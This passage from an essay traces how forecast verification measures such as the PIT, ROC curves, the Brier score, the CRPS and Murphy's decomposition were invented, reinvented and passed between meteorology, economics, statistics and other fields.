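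The PIT also comes from statistics. Murray Rosenblatt published a general version of the transform in 1952, and in 1984 Dawid proposed using it to check forecasts. Meteorologists developed the rank histogram in the mid-1990s, shortly before Diebold, Gunther and Tay brought the PIT to economists' attention. The two checks are nearly the same, but economists did not need the rank histogram to arrive at theirs.

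The ROC curve came from research on radar, where operators had to distinguish aircraft echoes from noise. Psychologists and doctors were using it before Ian Mason introduced it to weather verification in 1982. Banks that use ROC curves for their loans may therefore have adopted the method from a field other than meteorology.

### Meteorologists who repeated 1884

Meteorologists also reinvented measures already published in their own journals. Murphy writes that Palmer and Allen arrived at Gilbert's ratio in 1949 while trying to keep correct forecasts of "no rain" from dominating their results.

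Some measures were renamed even after someone had identified the originals. In 1990 Schaefer named Gilbert's chance-corrected measure the Gilbert skill score, but by 1994 another author was calling it the equitable threat score. Flueck acknowledged in a footnote that the "true skill statistic" of 1987 was identical to Peirce's measure.

The economists Granger and Pesaran linked tests of market timing to the Kuipers score, which is named after a meteorologist and dates from 1954 in the Netherlands. The philosopher Peirce had published almost the same measure seventy years earlier. The Kuipers score originally differed slightly because it corrected for chance with long-term climate frequencies instead of the frequencies in the sample.

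Murphy notes that several reviews and bibliographies had listed the early papers since the late 1930s, but that few people seem to have read them. If meteorologists could miss work in their own field, an economist could easily reinvent a simple formula without knowing that meteorologists already used it. The Brier score is especially weak evidence of borrowing when it appears without its name, because statisticians had averaged squared errors since the early nineteenth century. Murphy's three-part decomposition of the score is stronger evidence, particularly when an author also uses his terms.

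### People and papers that joined the fields

Robert Winkler worked in both decision analysis and meteorology. According to INFORMS's *Robert L. Winkler*, he wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago's business school on how to assess the probabilities people hold before they see new data. He finished it in 1966 and two years later was publishing with Murphy in a meteorological journal. He also held a visiting post at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and served as an associate editor of journals in statistics, finance and management science.

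Ideas moved both into and out of meteorology. Epstein's score for ordered categories came from meteorology, but James Matheson and Winkler published the continuous version, the CRPS, in *Management Science* in 1976. Nearly thirty years later, Gneiting and Raftery wrote that the CRPS had "lately attracted the attention of meteorologists".

Decision analysis had reached meteorology earlier. Wilks writes that Epstein apparently introduced it to the field's literature in a 1962 paper on Bayesian decision making. Epstein then supervised Murphy's doctorate, and Murphy taught Wilks. The methods that Murphy later passed on to other fields therefore drew partly on the work of statisticians.

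Murphy and Winkler also wrote directly for statisticians. Their 1984 review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, where Winkler was then an associate editor. Two of its stated aims were "to acquaint statisticians with this body of literature" and to discuss how weather forecasting related to probability forecasting in other fields. The review does not show how many statisticians took up the methods.

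Tilmann Gneiting, a statistician, later did much to connect the fields. His 2007 article with Raftery on proper scores appeared in the same journal. In another paper that year, Gneiting and colleagues questioned the PIT check that econometricians had been recommending. They used Thomas Hamill's example from meteorology, in which faulty forecasts produce a flat histogram.

Many people now learn the theory from such statistical works. Lindgren (2026) says the theory sections of *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, a set of notes with computer code, are "mostly inspired by" Gneiting and Raftery. A student who uses these notes to score sales forecasts will be applying methods partly developed for weather but learned from statisticians.

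Shared software has made this even easier. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) describes a package for the R programming language and demonstrates it on rainfall and US economic growth. The same program can score an ensemble of weather model runs or a set of simulated economic outcomes. It also includes a formula for the CRPS of the two-piece normal, the distribution the Bank of England used for its fan charts.

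Jordan and colleagues thought that computational difficulties had held back the use of the CRPS. The obvious method compares every simulated value with every other, which takes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 values. Sorting the values first reduces this to about 130,000 steps. Anyone can now use the score without reading Epstein or Matheson and Winkler, so citations of their papers probably understate how widely it is used.

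General works on forecasting also cover these fields together. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review by 80 authors with an introduction by Winkler, covers weather, inflation, elections and epidemics.

### How much was adopted

In May 2020 Pohle knew of only two papers in statistics or econometrics that had applied Murphy's decomposition to data, one by Galbraith and van Norden and the other by Lahiri and Wang, which had inspired Lo. Pohle also named two general works that covered it, the chapter by Diebold and Lopez and a 2016 book by Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann. By then, meteorologists had used the decomposition for decades and had extended it to the CRPS, the logarithmic score and forecasts of quantiles.

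Pohle described resolution as a concept that people outside meteorology hardly knew. This gap mattered in practice because economists often relied on the probability integral transform (PIT) or on counts of how often outcomes fell inside a stated range, and neither measures resolution.

Pohle's count was based on personal knowledge rather than a systematic search, and it did not cover actuarial work such as Lo's. Statisticians have since narrowed the gap by developing tests for the separate components and applying them to surveys of inflation forecasts.

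Many businesses were not yet scoring probabilities. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) summarised surveys of businesses and other organisations from 1982 to 2007. These organisations mostly used squared, absolute or percentage errors, which measure how far a single predicted number was from the outcome.

Citation databases give only a partial picture of the spread. RePEc's list of works citing Diebold and Rudebusch includes studies of currency crises, stock market bubbles, shipping and the pork industry in Quebec. But RePEc covers economics, so its list doesn't show how often other fields used the paper. Some researchers may also have cited it for its study of leading indicators and never calculated a Brier score. The MaRDI portal for mathematical research lists just two works that cite Gneiting and Raftery, which must be far too low, since Pohle, Lindgren, and Jordan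 and colleagues already make three. Measuring the spread between fields would require a database that covers all of them, and someone would have to read the papers to find out why they cite the work.

Psychology, medicine and machine learning also use the methods, and again acquired them by different routes. By 1977, psychologists were using Murphy's decomposition to study whether people's confidence in their answers was justified. They probably borrowed it directly, since one of them, Sarah Lichtenstein, also worked with Murphy on the survey of what people in Eugene, Oregon, thought a 30% chance of rain meant. Doctors use ROC curves to assess diagnostic tests, and epidemiologists have software that applies the logarithmic score to forecasts of disease counts. Programmers often train classifiers on the same score, under the name "log loss" or "cross-entropy". Computer science students can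 also learn the theory without studying meteorology. The University of Victoria's *CSC 581A/482A Reading guide for Savage (1971)* assigns them most of Savage's paper.
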